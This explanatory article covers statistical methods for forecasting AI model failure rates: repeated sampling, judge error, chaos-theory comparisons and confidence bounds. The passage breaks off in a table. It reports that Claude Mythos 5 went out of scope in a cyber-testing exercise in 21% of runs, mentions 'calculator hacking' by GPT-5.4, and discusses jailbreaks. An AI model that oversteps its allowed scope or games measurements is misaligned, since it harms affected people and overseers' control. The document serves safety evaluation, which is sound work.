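# Predicting how often AI models misbehave when single outputs cannot be predicted

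## From single outputs to failure rates

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance. If asked the same question twice, it can give a helpful answer the first time and a false or harmful one the second. Developers and regulators who want to know whether a model is safe to use therefore try to estimate how often it misbehaves, much as an insurer estimates how many houses will burn next year without knowing which.

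In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise, in ways that affected real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). A tester who ran the exercise only once would have had about a four in five chance of seeing no such behavior. The 21% rate applies to a setup with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

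### One prompt, many answers

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, on which each token occupies a segment as long as its probability. A token with probability 0.45 may be the most likely one, but the dart misses it 55% of the time.

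The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. For an answer w1, w2, …, wT to a prompt x:

P(answer | x) = P(w1 | x) × P(w2 | x, w1) × … × P(wT | x, w1, …, wT−1)

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing it seven times in a row is 0.45^7, about 0.0037, or one in 270. (Aboulalaâ gives 0.0023, which is the value for 0.42.) After a hundred tokens the chance is below one in 10^34. So nobody can predict a long answer word for word, even though the model computes the probability of every possible token at each step. The *output distribution* for a prompt is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible answers to it.

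Developers can change the probabilities of the next token before the model samples it. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95, and discards the rest. Both settings can change how often a model fails, so any failure rate applies only to the model with the settings used to measure it. For example, a bad answer that depends on a very unlikely token can disappear under top-p and return when someone turns it off.

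Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, the same prompt often gives different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add, so the result depends on the order of the additions, and that order changed with the number of other requests on the server. These tiny rounding differences grew into different texts, as small disturbances grow in chaotic systems such as the weather.

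When the order of additions was fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. This repeatability does little for safety, because we still can't use the answer to one prompt to predict how the model will respond to a different prompt or to the same request worded differently.

### Prompts vary, and so do answers

A model's *prompt distribution* is the mix of inputs it receives, in a test or in use. Each prompt is drawn at random from this mix, and the model then samples its answer at random. An answer is a failure if it shows the undesired behavior, as judged by a fixed criterion. The *per-prompt failure probability*, p(x), is the chance that one sampled answer to prompt x is a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell,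 Singhal et al., 2026) calls it query risk. The *failure rate*, r, is the average of p(x) over the prompt distribution.

Two models with the same failure rate can pose different practical problems. If model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, and model B always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the others, both have a failure rate of 1%. A tester can tell them apart by repeating prompts, but not by taking one answer to each of many prompts. Model B's developer can look for the prompts that cause failures and fix or block them. Model A has no such set of prompts, and a user who asks it the same thing 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one failure.

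Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of variation with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For a behavior that either occurs or does not, it reads:

r(1 − r) = variance of p(x) across prompts + average of p(x)(1 − p(x))

Wang calls the first term on the right data variance and the second prediction variance. The total is 0.0099 for both models, but it is all prediction variance for model A and all data variance for model B. Sampling each prompt many times averages out the prediction variance, but only adding more prompts reduces the data variance, which comes from the chance selection of prompts.

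Real models lie between A and B, and Angell and colleagues show how much harmful behavior can be missed by testing only one answer per prompt. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's training to refuse). When each model gave one answer, made of its most likely tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but ended ten points below Llama-3.1-8B. For many of these requests, p(x) seems to be small but above zero, which cannot be detected from one harmless answer.

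### What a small probability does at scale

Suppose that each use of a model fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of failures is np. The relevant n is the *deployment size*, the number of prompts a model handles over the period in question. For a failure probability of one in a million:

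| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the middle row, a million uses bring one failure on average, but about 37% of the time they bring none, and about 26% of the time they bring two or more. In a footnote on this case, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance of at least one failure as np. This approximation is good when np is far below one, but here it gives 1 when the answer is 0.63.

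In the bottom row, the number of failures in a billion uses has a standard deviation of about 32, so it will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100, even though nobody can predict which uses will fail. This holds only if p is right and the uses are independent. Failures that share a cause, such as a jailbreak that thousands of people copy, come in clusters and make the count vary much more.

When p(x) differs between prompts, the chance of at least one failure over n given prompts is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p(x)). Jones and colleagues call this aggregate risk in Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. It can be high even when no single prompt has a high failure probability. They note that tests usually use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. Their example is a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing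 but works after about a million attempts in use. If a failure occurs once in a million uses, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a one in a thousand chance of catching it. A test with no failures gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, but with 1,000 prompts that bound is far above one in a million.

### Every rate depends on a judge

A *judge* has to decide which answers count as failures. The judge may be a person, a simple rule (for example, any answer without a refusal phrase counts as harmful) or another language model with written instructions. When predictions cover billions of uses, the judge is usually software.

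The choice of judge can change a measured failure rate several-fold. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had given under one type of attack. One of the researchers also labeled every answer by hand and found failure rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The automated judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Changing the cutoff for a single judge could also change the rate several-fold. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as failures and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Two judges disagreed about which model was worse. A classifier from the HarmBench test suite gave rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, though this gap could still be due to chance after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation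 tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Much of its high rate for Llama-3 came from refusals that it flagged as harmful, mostly refusals to help with bombs or weapons.

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 answers that the human labeler had marked as failures. One person assigned the labels using one written criterion, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

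For rare failures a judge's false alarms do the most damage. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula, which in terms of failures is:

judged rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it lets pass. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a million answers contain 100 failures. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 95 of them, along with 9,999 harmless answers. The judged rate is therefore about 1%, a hundred times too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this by estimating both error rates on answers that people have labeled and solving for the true failure rate. That works well for common failures. But when the true rate is one in 10,000, an error of 0.01 percentage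 points in the estimated specificity is as large as the rate itself. For a judge with 99% specificity, reducing the standard error to that size would take about a million labeled answers.

The same arithmetic applies to the repeated-sampling result of Angell and colleagues. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples. False alarms probably do not explain the whole jump to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9% with the same judge and requests. This assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on both models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems with the same true risk receive expected failure rates of 0.46 and 0.60 only because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

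Prediction can be useful even when the judge is imperfect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) state that their rates are the outputs of fixed and possibly imperfect measuring procedures. They run the same procedures before and after a model's release, so whether the forecast came true is a matter of fact. For one misbehavior of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they call calculator hacking, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2.

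### Averages, tails and the claim of safety

A claim that a model is safe can in principle rest on predicted rates even when nobody can predict a single output, as the billion uses in the table show. The predicted rate must still hold for the prompts people actually use, and there must be reason to think it is low enough for the harm at stake. For invented citations, the average may be all that matters. But when the harm is working instructions for a weapon, the chance of even one failure matters, so the estimate has to include the *tail*, the rare end of the distribution where the least likely or most harmful cases lie.

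A few thousand sampled answers are enough to estimate an average failure rate of 1% well enough for most purposes. Much rarer failures are harder to measure this way, partly because they require so many samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) puts the probabilities of interest between 10^-5 and 10^-9 and calls plain sampling infeasible in that range. At 10^-9, a tester would need ten billion answers to expect ten failures.

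Rare failures may also be concentrated in a few prompts. If a model fails half the time on one prompt in a million and never on the others, its failure rate is one in two million, and a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss the bad one. If a user finds that prompt and shares it, the failure rate can rise far above one in two million. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, cite this kind of change in the prompts, called distribution shift, as a reason to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling.

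## What chaos theory predicts, and how far language models resemble it

Forecasters cannot tell whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but they have a good idea how many rainy days London will have. Chaos theory explains how a system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable on average. Similarly, a language model's failure rate can be predictable even when its individual answers are not, and several researchers have studied language models as chaotic systems. The comparison is useful mostly for identifying the conditions under which an average can be predicted. Language models meet some of these conditions better than the weather does, and others worse.

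### How small errors grow

A chaotic system follows exact rules with no randomness in them, yet two copies that start almost identically soon behave differently. Mathematicians call this *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. While the gap between the two copies is small, it grows roughly exponentially:

gap after t steps ≈ initial gap × e^(λt)

The number λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which small gaps grow. If it is negative, they shrink. A positive exponent sets a *prediction horizon*, the time until an error in the starting data has grown too large for the forecast to be useful:

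horizon ≈ ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error) ÷ λ

Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that Edward Lorenz found this sensitivity to starting conditions in 1963, in a model of moving air with only three variables. It limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, however accurate the starting data are. Better measurements extend that limit only slowly, because it grows with the logarithm of their accuracy.

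The *logistic map*, first used as a model of insect populations, shows all this in one line. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new one:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the map x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.84, then 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088. Error growth is easier to see if x is written as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1. Since 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) equals sin²(2πθ), each step doubles θ and keeps only the fractional part, so it also doubles any error in θ. A single step can stretch a small error in x up to fourfold or shrink it almost to nothing, but the long-run average is a factor of two per step, so the Lyapunov exponent is λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

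An error of 10^-10 grows to 10^-10 × 2^33 ≈ 0.86 after 33 steps. By then it covers most of the range from 0 to 1, so the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only ten steps.

Yet it is easy to predict how often x will exceed 0.9. For almost every starting value, the share of time that the map spends near each x follows the density

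1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

This density is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. Integrating it from a to 1 gives the share of time spent above a, 1 − (2/π) arcsin(√a), which is 20.5% for a = 0.9. This is because repeated doubling spreads θ evenly between 0 and 1, and sin²(πθ) exceeds 0.9 for 20.5% of those values. Two typical starting values that differ by 10^-10 lead to the same share, even though their paths are unrelated after 33 steps.

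"Almost every" allows for exceptions. For example, a trajectory that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there, so it never exceeds 0.9. But a starting value picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

### What keeps the average predictable

The density above is an *invariant distribution*. If we draw a million starting values from it, one step of the map moves nearly all of them but leaves their distribution essentially unchanged. The map is also *ergodic*, meaning that the fraction of time one long trajectory spends in each region matches that region's probability under the invariant distribution. Without ergodicity, a system could have two separate regions with different statistics, and its long-run average would depend on where it started.

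The prediction also holds only if the rule stays fixed. If the 4 in the formula becomes 3.83, nearly every trajectory ends up cycling through 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, and spends a third of its time above 0.9 instead of a fifth. This 4% change in the rule raises that share by more than half, and even a perfect record of the old system's behavior would not have revealed this in advance.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies similar conditions to human brains. A chaotic brain's behavior can still be predictable if it depends on statistics that do not drift over time and have only one possible long-run pattern. But the distribution of possible behaviors could itself change chaotically, which would make the statistics unpredictable too. AI Impacts leaves open whether this happens in brains. The same question arises for a language model whose output distribution changes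 with the wording of a prompt.

### How forecasters use and check probabilities

Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running their model many times, a method called *ensemble forecasting*. Each run starts from a slightly different state of the atmosphere that fits the measurements. If 30 of 100 runs bring rain, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (Howard and Barnes, 2026) describes the aim as sampling from the range of outcomes possible given what is known at the start.

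A single day can't show that a 30% forecast of rain was wrong. Forecasters collect many days with that forecast and check whether it rained on about 30% of them, then do the same for other percentages. Forecasts that pass this test are *calibrated*. The test is slow for rare events, because an event with a daily chance of one in a thousand happens about once every three years, and collecting ten cases takes about 27 years.

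Calibration is also not enough. If it rains on 40% of days in the long run, a forecast of 40% every day is calibrated but useless for planning tomorrow. Forecasters therefore compare an ensemble with climatology, which means guesses based on historical records alone. Howard and Barnes use a skill score that is zero when a forecast does no better than climatology and positive when it does better. They tested AI forecasts on a simplified atmosphere with 40 variables. The skill was positive at short range but close to zero at about five Lyapunov times. (One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, during which a small error grows about 2.7-fold.)

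A forecast can be good for each place separately but bad for several places together. Howard and Barnes trained an AI model to forecast sea levels at eight stations on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. Its forecasts for individual stations beat climatology at every range, but its predictions of how levels at different stations move together were worse than random draws from past years. Such errors matter when preparing for several floods at once. If two towns each have a 10% chance of flooding, the chance that both flood is 1% if the floods are independent and 10% if they always coincide. Similarly, we can know a language model's failure rate without knowing whether its failures will come all at once.

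The further ahead a weather forecast goes, the more its simulation runs spread out, until they cover the full range of weather normal for the season and today's conditions no longer help predict the weather. AI Impacts puts this limit at about ten days and notes that beyond it, historical statistics predict better than a detailed model. These long-run statistics are the climate, and they change with outside conditions such as sunlight and greenhouse gases.

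A language model's probability of failing on a given prompt is like a weather forecast, because it depends on one particular starting point. Its overall failure rate is more like the climate, because it is an average over many prompts and changes when the mix of prompts changes.

### Rounding errors that change whole answers

Language models can be sensitive to tiny differences even without random sampling, as in the Thinking Machines experiment at temperature zero. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that runs language models has begun to adopt the practice of adding numbers in a fixed order, which makes such answers repeatable.

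The number format matters too. Models usually compute with 16-bit numbers, in either BF16 or FP16 format. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, and both keep far fewer than the 32-bit format FP32. For example, both 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to 1.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such details affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature zero (greedy decoding) on 12 hardware setups, which differed in the type and number of processors and in how many prompts the software handled at once. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition math problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

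| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points in the first row is about what we would see if a coin flip decided whether the model got each of the 30 problems right. With 500 coin flips it would be 2.2 points, so the steadier scores on the larger test are expected. The two DeepSeek models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, vary more than the other two on both tests. A longer text has more places where a rounding error can change a token.

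These changes happen where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup. In another setup, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked "have" instead, and the rest of the answer was different.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared the number formats BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different texts in the two formats, depending on the model and the test. With TinyLlama, a small model, the texts differed for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the texts split. Rounding errors inside the model grew to about the same size whether or not the texts split. A split depended mainly on whether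 the top two tokens were nearly tied.

These changes can nearly cancel out in the overall score. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from BF16 to FP16, 19 of its 100 mathematics answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy moved from 27% to 28%. The totals were this close partly by luck, because if each of the 19 changes were equally likely to go either way, accuracy would typically shift by about four percentage points. In a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only 2% of answers changed between right and wrong.

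*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports the same pattern for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token. Changing settings such as the number of prompts processed at once altered individual answers but barely affected accuracy on the whole test.

Different texts can also produce the same result. When Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write computer programs in both formats, the texts were identical for only 26.2% of the tasks, but the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests for 97.6%. Behavior scores may therefore be much more stable than the exact wording.

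*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means a model gives exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outputs stay the same. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same. Predicting failure rates requires stable frequencies, which a model can have even if no two of its answers are alike.

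Joshi and colleagues also argue that deterministic runs understate the risk of rare harmful answers. The repeated-sampling results of Angell and colleagues support this. But these runs understate the risk because they test only one answer per prompt. A developer can remove rounding differences and still sample thousands of answers with different random numbers.

### Is text generation chaotic?

Chaos in the strict sense requires small differences to grow exponentially at a steady rate. Rounding errors that grow into different texts resemble chaos but may not meet this requirement. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for chaos in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They made tiny changes to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, then compared the answers under greedy decoding.

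At first the model wrote the same tokens with and without the change, and the difference in its internal state sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. The difference grew in jumps, so Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent. They instead counted the tokens before the texts first differed. They still see the hallmarks of chaos in the model, but the results on whole texts come from this one small model.

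They also limited how far back the model could look when choosing each token. With a limit of medium length, the texts never split. Once the model had written enough identical tokens, it could no longer look back to the altered prompt, so the change had no further effect. With a longer limit, the model could still look back to the prompt, and the texts split again, though later. So a small change in a prompt can have an effect hundreds of tokens later because the model keeps rereading the prompt.

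*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) did measure positive exponents, but in an altered system. This Jones is not the Jones of *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At each step, Jones averaged the lists of numbers that represent all the tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and fed this blend back into the model after a fixed prompt. A language model normally adds one chosen token to the text instead. Each new blend replaced the previous one, so the text never got longer. Some recent methods for making models reason use similar blends.

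This loop either repeats itself or becomes chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a small push to the model's internal state. Jones found both behaviors in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of chaotic runs on the smallest model, the median exponent was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a rounding error of 10^-16 would grow to size one in about 120 steps. When Jones changed only how the software grouped the computations, 173 of 192 chaotic loops produced different text, compared with 7 of 192 repeating ones.

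The loop has invariant distributions because its state can never leave a bounded region, but its long-run behavior is still not easy to predict. In one region of settings that Jones mapped, about 20% of the settings allowed two families of repeating text, and the starting point could decide which one appeared. Chaotic behavior could also be temporary. Of 384 loops that looked chaotic in a short test, 65 later began to repeat themselves. One did so only after 97,500 steps, so a tester who had watched it for 90,000 steps would have made a wrong forecast.

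Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the text grows, is a different system. Farid reviewed about 200 papers and sorted the parallels between language models and dynamical systems into proved, measured and conjectured ones. For text generation, the measured parallels include repetition loops, where a model writes the same phrase over and over, and the divergence of texts that start almost alike. It is still a conjecture that some prompts lead into loops and others do not, just as starting points determine where a physical system ends up. Nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary text generation, so we have no formula for its prediction horizon.

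The chance of leaving a repetition loop at a given step can be calculated exactly, because the text so far is known and so are the model's scores for all possible next tokens. If only one other token is likely, and its score is lower than the repeated token's by a gap Δ, the chance of leaving is about e^(−Δ/T) at a low temperature T. With a gap of 4, this is 0.03% at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.8, about twenty times higher. Farid checked this relation on real loops in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found a good match. The gap usually widened over the first few repetitions, making the loop harder to leave, and then leveled off.

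The same experiments show that a rate can depend heavily on one setting. At a temperature of 0.8, 82% of GPT-2's texts were coherent by Farid's automatic measures. The share was below 25% at 0.6, where the texts were too repetitive, and at 0.9, where they were too disordered.

### Where a language model is easier to predict than the weather

A weather forecast relies on an imperfect model and imperfect measurements, and nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from the same starting point. Testers of a language model avoid both sources of error because they can run the real model on exactly the same prompt as often as their budget allows. In Howard and Barnes's simplified atmosphere, ensembles made with the true equations largely avoided the errors that AI forecasts made in joint predictions, which suggests that sampling the real system is valuable.

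Restarting the model also removes the need to assume ergodicity, which means that averages over time match the underlying probabilities. Climate scientists need this assumption because they have only one history of the Earth. A tester who restarts the model for every answer to a prompt gets independent draws from the same output distribution, so the share of failures approaches the prompt's failure probability by the law of large numbers. This holds whether or not text generation is chaotic. But when an AI agent works on one task for weeks, each complete run is a single draw, and testers may be able to complete only a few.

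Anyone who has the model's weights can also read the probability of every token directly, which forecasters cannot do for the chance of rain. Rounding makes these probabilities slightly imprecise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. But even a tiny variation may be large relative to a probability of one in a million.

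A bigger obstacle is that many different answers usually count as a failure. To compute the per-prompt failure probability exactly, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10^400 possible answers of 100 tokens, and a judge would have to classify each one, so testers have to estimate the sum.

### Where the comparison breaks down

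The theorems about long-run averages assume that a system can keep returning to the same states. A very simple text generator that chooses each word based only on the previous two can do this, because it has a finite number of two-word states. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states that the frequencies in one long text from such a generator approach a single invariant (or stationary) distribution if every state can eventually lead to every other and the generator does not go through them in a fixed cycle.

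A language model generates each token from the whole text so far. Farid points out that this text grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state and the usual theorems do not apply directly.

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. If the software drops the oldest token whenever the window is full, the number of possible states is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that the model then has a unique stationary distribution, which does not depend on the prompt. In a toy model with a two-token vocabulary and a three-token window, generation came close to this distribution after 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 steps at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it was still not close after a million steps.

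The theorem is of little practical use for a real model. Zekri and colleagues' bound on the speed of convergence depends on the smallest chance of getting from one full window of text to any other. GPT-3's vocabulary and context length allow more than 10^9600 possible windows, so that chance is below 10^-9600 and the bound guarantees nothing within any realistic time. The proof also requires every token to have some chance of being chosen, which isn't true under top-p sampling.

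Faster convergence would not help much either, because the stationary distribution describes what a model writes after the prompt has lost all influence. A safety tester wants to know how the model responds to the prompt, and most answers end long before the prompt stops mattering. The useful average for predicting misbehavior is therefore still the failure rate over the prompts that people send.

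Unlike the weather, the mix of prompts follows no fixed law, because users learn from each other and change what they send. Rewording a request can also change its failure probability, sometimes by a large factor. A tester who has measured the output distribution for one wording very precisely may therefore still know little about another.

The comparison is weakest for rare events. The logistic map's formula gives the frequency even of values that nobody has seen, without running the map. For example, the share of time that x spends within a tiny distance ε of 1 is about (2/π)√ε, or one step in 1.6 million for ε = 10^-12. For language models, we have such a formula only in special cases, such as leaving a repetition loop. No known law describes how the chance of a harmful answer falls off across prompts, so testers have to estimate the tail from the answers they have seen or find a way to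 make rare failures more frequent.

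## Counting failures and bounding the rate

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the model many times and count the failures. This method, called *plain sampling* or naive Monte Carlo, needs no access to the model's internals and no guess about which prompts are dangerous. Its weakness is that it needs many more runs when failures are rare.

### From a count to an interval

A tester draws n prompts at random from the prompt distribution and samples one answer to each, with the temperature and other settings that users will get. A judge decides whether each answer is a failure, and the tester divides the number of failures, k, by n. If the judge makes no mistakes, k/n equals the failure rate r on average, even if a few prompts cause all the failures.

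A single test can still miss by a lot, so the tester also needs a range of plausible rates. When the trials are independent, the chance of exactly k failures is the binomial probability:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which dates from 1934, comes from this formula. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of k or more failures is 2.5%. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of intervals made this way will contain it. In the cybersecurity exercise where Claude Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, the measured rate is 21%, but the interval runs from 10% to 36%.

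Many evaluations use an easier formula for the 95% interval, k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on 80,000 simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

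That simulation drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, and the formula does much worse when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the test has 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Overall, the interval in this example contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

If a model produces no failures in a test of 100 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 3.6%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for this test, since all three upper limits lie between 3.5% and 3.7%.

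When failures are rare, the relative precision of an estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. With k failures, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, which is 32% for ten failures and 10% for a hundred. If a model fails once in a million answers on average, it takes about a hundred million answers to observe a hundred failures.

### The rule of three

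If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

r ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. A clean test of 1,000 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. (The upper limit of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is a little higher, about 3.7/n, because it allows for a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.)

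Each failure in the test raises the bound:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Trials for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

These bounds hold if the tester chose n in advance. A tester who extends the test after every failure until the bound looks low enough has more than a 5% chance of ending up with a bound below the true rate.

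Generating three million answers is affordable. At 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, it costs $15,000, excluding the cost of judging the answers. At the same price, bounding the failure rate at one in a billion would cost $15 million.

### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Good test prompts take work to write, so testers often sample each one many times. Repeated samples give less information about the overall failure rate than the same number of samples from different prompts.

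The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how much less. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts: 0 if all prompts carry the same risk, and 1 if each prompt either always or never causes a failure. For M prompts with m answers each, the equivalent number of independent trials is:

M × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose a tester samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt is 0.3. The effective sample size is then 10,000/30.7, or about 326, so the tester could learn as much about the failure rate from one answer to each of 326 prompts. Sampling more answers to the same 100 prompts could raise the effective sample size only to about 333, because its limit is the number of prompts divided by ρ.

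Clustered standard errors are a common remedy. They widen the error bars according to how similar the results within each group are. Bowyer and colleagues tested them on simulated groups of related questions and found that, in small tests, the intervals still contained the true rate less often than they should.

When a test finds no failures, it provides no variation from which to estimate ρ, the correlation between answers to the same prompt, so corrections that depend on ρ don't help. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to 100 different prompts and all of them are harmless. If every prompt carries the same risk, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the model always fails on certain prompts and never on others, repeated answers add no information, so only the 100 prompts count and the bound is 3%. A tester who doesn't know which kind of model it is can safely claim only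 the 3% bound.

### Which prompts to sample again

Repetition is more useful for finding the prompts that can fail, since some harmful answers appear only after thousands of samples. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared sampling each prompt five times with sampling it 150 times in a separate run. They used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies.

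| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 answers per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
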